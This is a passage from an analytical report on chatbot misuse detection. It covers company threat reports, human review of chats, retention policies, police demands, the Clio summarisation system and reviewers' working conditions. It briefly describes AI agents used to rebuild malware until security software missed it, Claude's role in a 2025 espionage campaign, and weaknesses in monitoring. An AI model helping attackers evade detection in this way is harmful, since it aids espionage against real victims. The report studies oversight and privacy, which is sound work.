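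Low audience figures can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic wrote that it disrupted the 70 fake news sites before they could build an audience, but readers may instead have ignored the sites. The operators had registered the domains in mid-2025, the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, and the sites had published at least 8,913 articles.

### The companies' interest in the choice of cases

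OpenAI's need for data centres may have influenced its June 2026 report on Chinese operations. The report calls building data centres a foundation of American technological leadership, as one would expect from a company lobbying for them. OpenAI did have grounds for suspecting a campaign against companies in a strategic industry, because the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant had documented earlier Chinese operations against rare-earth companies. Even if the report is accurate, publishing it could also serve OpenAI's interests.

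Anthropic's accusations of model copying are against its competitors. Its September report states that only one of the misuse cases, a case of copying, involved its most advanced models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards on those models would explain this, but so would a failure to detect misuse of them. Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable is some evidence for strong safeguards.

OpenAI, citing internal signals, said that ChatGPT is used to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But a scammer who wants a message translated is harder to count than someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam. If OpenAI recognised only one in three of the scammers' requests, the two uses would be equally common.

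Some disclosures go against a company's interest. When Anthropic revealed how much of the work Claude had done in the 2025 espionage campaign, it admitted that its safeguards had failed, though it also advertised what Claude could do. But newspapers revealed the best-known cases in which staff read conversations and then arguably did too little, Tumbler Ridge and the questions about poisons.

### What outsiders have confirmed

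Outside evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies are inventing operations. X independently suspended accounts in the Tech and Tariffs network, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's reporting supports OpenAI's findings about the Burke Institute. Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group use a hacking method that involved redirecting hotel guests' internet traffic, and Microsoft published its own report on the method in July 2026.

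Outsiders can usually confirm the accounts, websites or malware described in a threat report, but they can't confirm how the chatbot was used because they don't have the prompts. They can also corroborate only the cases that the company chose to publish. Counting how many cases both outsiders and the company found independently could show something about the cases the company missed.

Suppose OpenAI finds ten operations on ChatGPT, outside researchers independently find eight, and four are on both lists. OpenAI has found half of the researchers' eight, which suggests it finds about half of all operations, or ten out of 20. If only one were on both lists, the estimate would be ten out of 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method fails when one side tips off the other, so the companies would have to record how each case began. It also overestimates OpenAI's share if everyone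 tends to find the same careless operators.

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details. The Russian group in the hotel case had AI agents check whether security software recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware if it did. Such a group would benefit from knowing which signal had given it away. But attackers would learn very little from a label such as "classifier" or "outside tip", and Anthropic already publishes some attackers' internet addresses and domains. Detection rates for each kind of misuse are more sensitive, since they could show attackers where a company is weak, but a company could give them to an auditor in confidence.

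### Making the reports testable

OpenAI already publishes totals for government requests for user data. It reported receiving 309 requests between July and December 2025 and disclosing data in response to 209, including only one of ten emergency requests. A threat report could give similar totals for the cases that reviewers read, dismissed, escalated and later reopened.

To show how long it takes to stop misuse, a company would need to publish the dates of the first misuse, the first flag, the first human review and the ban. Even then, the average would make the company look faster than it is, because an operation that has run unnoticed for two years isn't counted until someone finds it.

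A company can measure its catch rate with planted cases, because it knows how many there are. It could hire testers to run imitation operations on its service without telling the investigators. If the testers ran 50 and the investigators found 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. This would test the whole system, including the classifiers, whereas adding old cases to a review queue tests only the reviewers. The result would apply only to operations like the ones the testers had thought of.

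An outside auditor could check the decisions the company never publishes. An auditor who read 300 randomly chosen dismissals and found no mistakes could reasonably conclude that fewer than about one in 100 dismissals were wrong. The auditor would have to draw the sample, since the company could choose easy cases.

### OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is meant to cover violence prevention and other safety issues in the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also mentions an explanation of how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to these issues. Rijo adds that OpenAI intends to describe new safeguards and policy changes.

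None of this commits OpenAI to publishing how many cases its staff reviewed or how many they got wrong. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not promised to count the chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or to give error rates for the system that estimates whether a user is under 18. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement does not define the warning signs of violence. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", so it may not yet have good figures on its accuracy.

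The first edition could still be useful if it gave referrals for both quarters, because readers could then see whether the 200 between July and September were unusual. It will probably contain little about automatically ended chats, since OpenAI announced that safeguard on 30 October and planned to start introducing it over the following weeks. The anonymised examples will have the same weakness as the ten cases from June 2025 unless OpenAI chooses some at random and includes cases that its reviewers got wrong.

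## What users lose in privacy

Auditors can check a reviewer's decision, and investigators can connect messages sent months apart, only if the company has kept the conversations. Better detection therefore tends to reduce users' privacy, and most of the users who lose privacy have done nothing wrong.

### Who may read a chat and how long it lasts

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers view a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these. The company logs every access, so it should be able to tell if an employee opens an ex-partner's chats.

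Under Anthropic's stricter default, employees can't read a conversation unless the user has shared it as feedback or designated Trust & Safety staff need it to enforce the company's rules. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of people who work on training can also read chats from users who allow it, after the company has separated the chats from details such as the user's email address. Google's reviewers include people who work for outside providers.

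All three companies may keep some chats long after the user deletes them. The retention periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy pages.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Chats the company may keep longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Banned content and data from banned accounts: no stated limit |
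| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Automatically flagged chats: text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Chats that a person has reviewed: up to 3 years |

Anthropic's longer retention period applies as soon as software flags a conversation, before any person has confirmed the flag. In the worked example of a billion conversations a day, 81 true flags and 10,000 false ones remained each day after the second filter. A company that kept all the flagged conversations for two years would accumulate about 59,000 dangerous ones and 7.3 million harmless ones. Anthropic may also keep a safety score for five years after deleting the text, and without the text nobody can check whether the score was right.

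Deleting a chat doesn't reliably prevent review. Suppose a Claude user writes a furious message about her landlord, a classifier flags it, and she then deletes the chat. It disappears from her history immediately, but Anthropic can keep the text and a reviewer can still read it. Opting out of training wouldn't prevent this either, because Anthropic may still use flagged chats to enforce its rules and improve its safety models.

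Temporary chats give users more privacy, but they can still be reviewed. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats and all chats from users who have turned off Keep Activity for 72 hours, and people may still review them. A 72-hour limit protects privacy well, but a reviewer may be unable to read what the user wrote the week before. The Tumbler Ridge shooter described gun violence over several days, so a reviewer who could read only the last three days of chats might have missed the beginning.

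Users usually find out about a review only if the company acts against them. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to problematic content by giving a warning or blocking the answer, and rarely issues a ban. OpenAI emails account warnings with a link for appeals. None of the three companies appears to promise to tell users when someone has read their chat and found nothing wrong. Telling users immediately could alert a dangerous person, but a company could wait until it had closed the case.

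### What Project Lily shows about removing names

The contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily read chats to improve the model, not to detect misuse. Cox says they read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so they evidently did not expect a human to read it.

The contractors don't see usernames, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. Before the contractors see the chats, OpenAI runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes the filter, a model for removing details such as names and bank account numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual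 identifiers and can remove too much or too little when it has little context. It would probably catch a full name but might leave in "the only vet on the island, whose husband left in May", which would identify her to anyone who lives there.

Because of these mistakes, a chat used for model improvement may not be anonymous even without a username. Users who don't accept that risk can at least opt out of this use.

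Removing personal details is a bigger problem in misuse review, because the reviewer needs some of them. A threat against "Tom, my manager at the Leeds depot" is much easier to assess than the same threat with his name and workplace removed, and the police could do nothing with the redacted version. OpenAI therefore does not promise to remove names before its safety reviewers read a chat. A company could hide personal details at first and reveal them only when a reviewer escalates the case. That would protect most harmless users, but the reviewer might dismiss a real threat if the filter hid the wrong detail.

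A chat chosen for quality rating could also lead someone to examine the user's behaviour, because OpenAI instructs the Lily contractors to escalate any task that raises potential safety concerns. Cox does not report who receives these cases.

### Questions under European law

Before publishing, Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, when it pointed to a help page. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) connects this to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. Hiding usernames from contractors therefore doesn't remove OpenAI's duty to tell users about the contractors. Whether a help page meets that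 duty is a separate question.

European law also requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" for security and for reviewing flagged interactions, which means that its interest, or the public's, must outweigh the user's. This is easier to argue when the review concerns a threat to kill someone than when it would only slightly improve the chatbot. Users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, but a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds, and it would presumably claim them for a credible threat.

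OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps data from banned accounts. Its European policy instead lists the factors it considers, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from unauthorised use. This may be lawful, because the law allows a company to give criteria instead of a number of years. But someone banned by mistake can't tell from the policy how long OpenAI will keep their chats.

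Italy's regulator has fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The case gives only a rough idea of how a European regulator might treat misuse review, because it was not about that practice.

### What governments and courts can demand

Police can demand chats whether or not the company considers the user dangerous. The table combines OpenAI's published figures for late 2024 with those for late 2025 and early 2026.

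| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account details, such as name and payment data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts and other data from 307. These figures exclude US national security demands, which the government lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 such demands for the period.

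Demands for content rose 11-fold between late 2024 and early 2026, but they affect very few people. Even if OpenAI complied with all 146 demands, they would cover about 200 accounts at the 2025 rate of about 1.4 accounts per successful demand. Hundreds of Lily contractors would exceed that number in a day if each read just one chat.

The written rules on disclosure to police are also fairly strict. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police any content, except in emergencies. It notifies the user first unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

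The larger risk is that stored chats make new kinds of demands for user data possible. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* discusses the first known US federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT and shared prompts and answers. Investigators asked OpenAI who had written two distinctive prompts, and also requested that user's other conversations. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited because it targeted one person whom the police already had reason to suspect.

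Pfefferkorn worries about "reverse prompt warrants", which would seek the identity of everyone who had asked a chatbot a particular question. After a poisoning, for example, the police might want the name of every user who had recently asked about the poison. The list might include the killer, but also hundreds of nurses, novelists and worried parents. US police have made similar demands for Google searches and location data, and Google eventually stopped storing Android users' location history. OpenAI requires government requests to identify the accounts "unambiguously", but she asks how it would apply that rule to a prompt that matched several users.

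Flagging could make such demands easier to fulfil. A company that has scored every chat for signs of poison-related misuse already has something close to the list the police want, although it will contain mistakes. A judge might refuse to authorise a search of the scores, but the search would be impossible if the company had deleted them.

Opponents in a civil case can also seek stored chats. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million randomly selected conversations in a lawsuit against the company. The newspaper had originally sought 1.4 billion. Earlier that year, a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted and temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Users therefore can't rely on a company's retention policy alone, because a court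 can override it.

### Summarising conversations so that fewer people read them

Software can summarise large numbers of conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this. The paper *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

Suppose Clio processes a million chats, including several thousand about brewing beer at home. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe the steps it would take:

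1. A small language model writes a short description of each request, such as "asks why a fermentation has stopped", and leaves out personal details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups.
3. Clio discards groups with too few chats or users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence summary.
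5. Another model grades the summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

An analyst would see that many people want help with home brewing, but not what any one of them wrote. The protection depends partly on the minimum group size. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 chats as an example, while the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying they aim for at least 1,000 users per group.

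Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category. That accuracy is good for learning what people use a chatbot for, but it doesn't show that Clio can find a dangerous individual. Clio would probably put a lone attacker's unusual request in a small group, which it discards, or in a large group about crime fiction, where the request would go unnoticed.

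Clio is more useful for finding coordinated activity and correcting classifiers. *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio found groups of chats that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged and others that it had missed. If a classifier keeps flagging players of a fantasy game, fixing it once could keep reviewers from reading thousands of players' chats. But when a group looks dangerous, somebody still has to trace it back to accounts and read some of the conversations.

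The summaries can also leak private information. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, Annamalai and colleagues extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats if they already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. An outside audit of the real system, done for Anthropic, failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who deliberately add misleading conversations to the data. The attack may be hard to carry out on the real service, but the result is a good reason to restrict who sees the summaries.

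### Services where no reviewer can look

Business customers can buy more privacy than ordinary ChatGPT users have. OpenAI normally keeps logs of requests from customers' software for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. With zero data retention, those logs contain no prompts or answers, though software can still check each request as it arrives. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse so that people can review them.

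OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models to investigate or prevent severe risks. People may then read content that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer planning an attack would have time to stop or move elsewhere.

From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required even zero-retention customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted the company's most capable models, because checking requests one at a time can miss a misuse campaign spread across several of them. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read the stored content, and every access went into a log they could not alter.

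On 19 August OpenAI announced a way to avoid such storage, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it did so after discussions with more than 100 business customers. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had found the requirement hard to reconcile with their duties of confidentiality.

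OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems are similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. Software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI. Anthropic's system also keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls, and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity.

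This could work better than ordinary review when a criminal has stolen a company's key, because the company knows whether its own staff sent the requests, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. It works much worse when the customer is the attacker, because the suspect is then the one with access to the evidence. The AI company could still cut off the account, but it could not read the conversation to check whether the alert was right.

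Anthropic's version was due to reach customers in phases starting later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic accepted a period without the stored data it had called necessary three months earlier. It may have decided that other safeguards were good enough for a while, but customers' objections clearly influenced the decision.

Encryption could bring similar privacy to ordinary users. In November 2025 OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company could not read them. It also said automated systems would look for dangers and might escalate the most serious to a small team of reviewers. The two plans conflict unless the system can release dangerous conversations to the reviewers, and that exception would need safeguards against misuse by insiders and governments.

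Unlike a messaging app, which only delivers messages, a chatbot has to decrypt a message to answer it. Confidential computing protects the decrypted message by running the model in a sealed part of the server that the operator cannot inspect, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute follows a similar principle. A classifier could run inside the sealed part and block an answer, but human reviewers could see only what the designers had allowed the system to release.

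Users get the most privacy by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. No company receives their prompts, so none can flag them, review them or hand them over to the police. This lets a doctor use the model on patients' records without trusting a company's retention policy, but it also means that no reviewer would notice someone using it to plan an attack.

### Comparing the gain with the loss

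A company that doesn't read chats loses more ability to detect some kinds of misuse than others. Investigators traced the model-copying campaigns largely through payment methods, traffic timing and other technical data, much of which a company can have without storing prompts in readable form. But a label such as "violence, high severity" would not have given OpenAI's employees enough information to debate whether the Tumbler Ridge user was dangerous. A label also would not let a specialist judge an answer about biological weapons, though vetting scientific customers in advance makes up for some of that loss.

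There is a good case for zero retention at a hospital or a bank, which has a known legal identity and its own security staff. The case is weaker for anonymous consumer accounts with access to the most capable models. Even for those accounts, companies could reduce how much privacy harmless users lose without giving up review.

A company could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting flagged chats soon after a reviewer dismisses them. In the worked example, reviewers dismiss 9,500 harmless conversations a day and pass on another 500. If the company deleted the dismissed ones after 30 days and kept the others for two years, it would hold about 650,000 harmless chats at any time, compared with 7.3 million if it kept them all for two years.

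The company would also lose the 16 dangerous conversations that reviewers wrongly dismiss each day. If one of those users wrote something worrying six months later, reviewers could not connect it to the earlier conversation. Auditors would have fewer old decisions to check. Keeping a small random sample of dismissals would give them enough, but the sample would leave out most of the conversations needed to recognise a returning user.

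### Whether people hold back

If people know that a reviewer might read their chats, some may stop asking about suicide, abortion or a violent partner. No study appears to have tested directly whether knowing about misuse review changes what people ask a chatbot.

The best related evidence concerns government surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30%, after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so many of the people who stayed away were probably just curious. Chatbot users have more reason to hold back, since they often reveal why they are asking, but they may worry less about a company than about an intelligence agency.

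Reminders about privacy can also make chatbot users more careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a panel that drew attention to personal information in their messages. Seven said they became more cautious, and one had begun to remove or fake private details before sending a prompt. The study was small, relied on self-reports, and did not present human review to participants as a reason for caution.

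The design of chatbots, however, encourages users to share more. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about their father's death. A warning in a help page may have little effect on someone in that position. A worker who handles Lily prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their prompts.

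A company could use a system like Clio to measure this effect by comparing how often users raised sensitive topics before and after a widely reported story about human review. It would need to allow for other news, and for users who kept asking but disguised their questions. A fall in questions about violence would be ambiguous, because dangerous users might have moved to a private model while harmless ones stopped asking. It would be more worrying if users asked less about suicide, since some of the people who stopped might not have asked anyone else.

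## The working conditions of reviewers

A tired or frightened reviewer will miss more threats, so reviewers' working conditions affect the public as well as the reviewers. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's review team is so small that it reads the most disturbing chats too late to help.

OpenAI has not published the review team's headcount, its backlog or the number of cases each reviewer handles. It seems to regard the team's small size as a good thing. In August 2025 it wrote of "a small team trained on our usage policies", and in November, when announcing its plans for encryption, it promised "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A small team means fewer strangers read private messages, but it also limits how many dangerous messages reviewers can read in time.

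In the worked example with assumed numbers, reviewing about 10,000 flagged conversations a day at five minutes each took 105 people. A team of ten could read 960 a day at that pace. About 9,000 would join the backlog every day unless the team spent less than half a minute on each conversation.

### Who does the work

Reviewers' working conditions are hard to find out because most reviewers are anonymous, which is sensible, since some of the people they ban are violent. OpenAI does name its investigators. For an online event in June 2026, it introduced Ben Nimmo as its principal investigator, alongside Albert Zhang, who had researched the security risks of new technology at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (OpenAI, 2026).

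It is often unclear who employs the reviewers. Microsoft gives the job to its own employees, while OpenAI's rules allow both staff and outside service providers to read chats when investigating abuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many of its reviewers work for outside firms, what targets they have or how long they stay. California law requires employers to put a salary range in job advertisements, so the public can see roughly what direct employees there earn, but not what outsourced reviewers abroad earn. Anthropic has warned applicants for jobs enforcing its rules that they may see sexual, violent or disturbing material and will have to be on call.

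Journalists have found out more about the contractors who help improve models, like those on Project Lily. Fortune (2025) noted in an article about Meta's contractors that using people for this purpose is common in the industry. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) describes workers who lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools in this work despite a ban. These workers were not looking for misuse, but a misuse reviewer with a long queue would face the same temptation. If a reviewer asked a chatbot whether a user was dangerous, the company would record a second automated judgement as a human one. The reviewer might also have passed a private conversation to another company.

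OpenAI has worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on how ChatGPT should answer people in distress. Its posts about human review don't mention counselling for the staff who read those people's messages.

Reviewers need to keep users' conversations secret, but secrecy about their own jobs mainly protects the company. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

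The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a later report on how OpenAI looks for leakers. When an article about internal matters appears, the security team reportedly gives it to a version of ChatGPT that can search employees' emails and Slack messages and suggest possible sources. It is unclear whether this has ever identified anyone, and it isn't aimed at reviewers in particular, but a reviewer who wanted to tell a journalist about a backlog would have to consider the risk of being identified.

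Whistleblower law may not help much either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A reviewer worried about one ignored threat would probably have to rely on another law.

### The Kenyan labellers

The best-known case of harm to people who read disturbing text for OpenAI involves workers who labelled training data, not reviewers of flagged conversations. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed that the company had hired Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, to label text in Kenya. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter,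 which, according to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, learned to detect similar text and remove it from ChatGPT's answers.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so these workers could not have reviewed ChatGPT's users. Their labels helped to automate detection. A reviewer today reads conversations that detection software has flagged and has to decide what to do about the user.

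The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. They told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A worker would have nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift but just over two at 250, too little to finish the longest ones.

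All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* makes the finding sound more general than four interviews can support. But the interviews do show that text alone can cause lasting distress.

In 2023 four former labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment, and more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. In April 2025 moderators' unions formed a global alliance, which wants limits on exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health care that continues after people leave the job.

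Most court cases about moderators' working conditions have involved social media. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, and in 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators there could sue Facebook's parent company, Meta. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and what training and support they receive. Chatbot companies could publish the same information about their reviewers without helping anyone evade detection.

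### How far research on moderators applies

*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 213 moderators about their mental health. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who more frequently saw distressing material reported more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms such as intrusive memories that come from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among those who had supportive colleagues or heard from others that their work mattered.

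The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the material caused the distress. Distressed people may also remember more of what upset them. On the other hand, the moderators who suffered most may have left the job before the survey, which would make the work look safer than it is.

A far higher figure comes from the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist in Nairobi, assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who volunteered, and concluded that 81% had severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They were suing over their treatment, had watched graphic videos, and had lost their jobs. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the average moderator's condition, though so many diagnoses are hard to dismiss altogether.

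No large study seems to have examined people who review chatbot conversations. Researchers lack a good questionnaire even for moderators in general, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025). This review of 143 papers from related occupations found 12 measures that researchers could adapt, but serious gaps in testing them in the regions where much moderation takes place.

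Chatbot reviewers probably see fewer shocking images than social media moderators. But they may spend an hour reading one person's thoughts and then have to decide whether that person is about to kill someone, which a moderator deleting a video doesn't usually have to do. Sarah's comparison with diaries suggests a kind of strain that surveys about graphic material could easily miss. A reviewer may also learn from the news that a user whose case they closed has hurt somebody.

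Lawyers who represent traumatised people may be a closer comparison, because they too read long, distressing accounts and feel responsible for what happens next. In *Secondary Traumatic Stress in Attorneys and Their Administrative Support Staff* (2011), Levin, Albert and colleagues compared 238 lawyers from a public defender's office in Wisconsin with 109 support staff. The lawyers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, depression and burnout. Longer hours and more contact with traumatised clients accounted for the difference. These lawyers met their clients in person, which reviewers never do, but the result makes it plausible that a heavy workload contributes to the harm.

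### Tiredness, turnover and fear of escalating

Strict time limits do the most damage when conversations are long. A chat of 20,000 words takes 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer with five minutes can read about a sixteenth of it and has to rely on the software to pick out the right part. The reviewer therefore misses much of the context, which is supposed to be the reason for using a person.

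Distress can have a similar effect if reviewers protect themselves by skimming the worst passages. It may also make them quit, and their replacements need time to learn. Suppose a new reviewer takes three months to become fully competent. About a sixth of the team is then still learning at any time if reviewers stay for 18 months on average, and half if they stay for six. Nobody outside the companies knows which average is closer to the truth.

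Reviewers may also hesitate to escalate, because an escalated case takes up a manager's time and may end in a dispute, while a dismissed one usually gets no further attention. The Decoder reported that staff who urged OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter were overruled, and plaintiffs quoted by OPB allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. If staff believe that, they may stop recommending referrals they expect managers to reject. There is no public evidence that any have done so, and the publicity since the shooting could just as well make reviewers escalate too much to avoid blame.

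Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should judge whether a threat is credible, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge case supports him in one respect, because local police knew things about the shooter that a reviewer reading her chats could not have known. They had already visited her home over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it.

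Marple's approach would relieve reviewers of a judgement they are badly placed to make. But they would still have to choose which cases to send to the police, because no police force could assess thousands of flagged chats a day.

### Rotation, summaries, counselling and more staff

A company could rotate reviewers between violent cases and milder work such as spam. This may help, since moderators with less frequent exposure reported less distress in a survey by Spence and colleagues. But rotation spreads the exposure over more people without reducing the total. It also interrupts cases that last for weeks, unless the same reviewer can return to them.

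Software could summarize a long chat in a paragraph and let the reviewer open only the passages needed for a decision, which would reduce how much the reviewer has to read. The closest evidence comes from a study of images, *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), in which Das, Dang and Lease blurred disturbing pictures and let crowdworkers reveal parts of them as needed. This reduced the emotional strain without making the work slower or less accurate.

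Summarizing text may not work as well as blurring images, because a blurred image keeps its overall shape, whereas a summary can leave out the one sentence that matters. For example, "The user expresses anger at a colleague" could describe a bad day or a death threat. Reviewers should therefore always be able to open the original, and the company should test whether they dismiss more real threats when they start from a summary.

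The evidence for counselling is mixed and depends on the kind. A 2002 Cochrane review of 15 trials found that a single debriefing session after a traumatic event did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. In one trial, people who had the session were more likely to have the disorder a year later. The trials studied people such as accident victims, not staff who see disturbing material every day, but they are a reason not to rely on a compulsory chat after a bad case to protect reviewers. Regular access to a therapist is more promising, if reviewers can go during working hours without falling behind on a target. The Kenyan workers said their sessions were so rare because of the demands of their job.

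Feedback would cost much less. If the police told a company what came of its referrals, managers could tell the reviewers concerned. This would help reviewers correct their judgement, and the survey suggests that knowing their work matters may also protect them. Bad news would reach them too, so they should hear it from a manager before they read it in a newspaper.

Adding reviewers is the most direct way to reduce delay, because waiting times rise steeply as a team nears full capacity. Suppose cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes an average of five minutes per case. A standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of about 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 95 minutes at 95%, and more than eight hours at 99%. A larger team sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but they would still rise sharply near full capacity. Trying to eliminate idle time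 therefore creates long delays, and it also gives reviewers less chance to recover.

A company would need about 147 reviewers working five days a week to have 105 on duty every day, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $22 million a year, or about two cents per user for a company with a billion users. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a large chatbot company to leave its review team overwhelmed, though hiring more reviewers also exposes more people to the material.

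The company could test these remedies by introducing them one team at a time. It would measure each team's distress, resignations and detection rate for planted threats before and after the change. If reviewers caught more threats with shorter shifts or more time per case, the company would have a reason to keep the change even if it cared only about detection.

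## Whether companies should have to report users to the police

In the United States and Canada, a chatbot company must report child abuse material, but it can decide what to do about a user who seems to be planning a murder. European Union law gives companies a broader duty to report, though it is unclear whether that duty covers chatbot conversations.

| | Must report | May disclose in an emergency | Left to the company |
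| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement of children | User data, if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Whether to report threats of violence, and at what threshold |
| Canada | Child sexual abuse material | Personal information, if an emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Whether to report threats of violence, and at what threshold |
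| European Union | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, if the company is a hosting service | Personal data, if disclosure is necessary to protect someone's life | What counts as grounds for suspicion |

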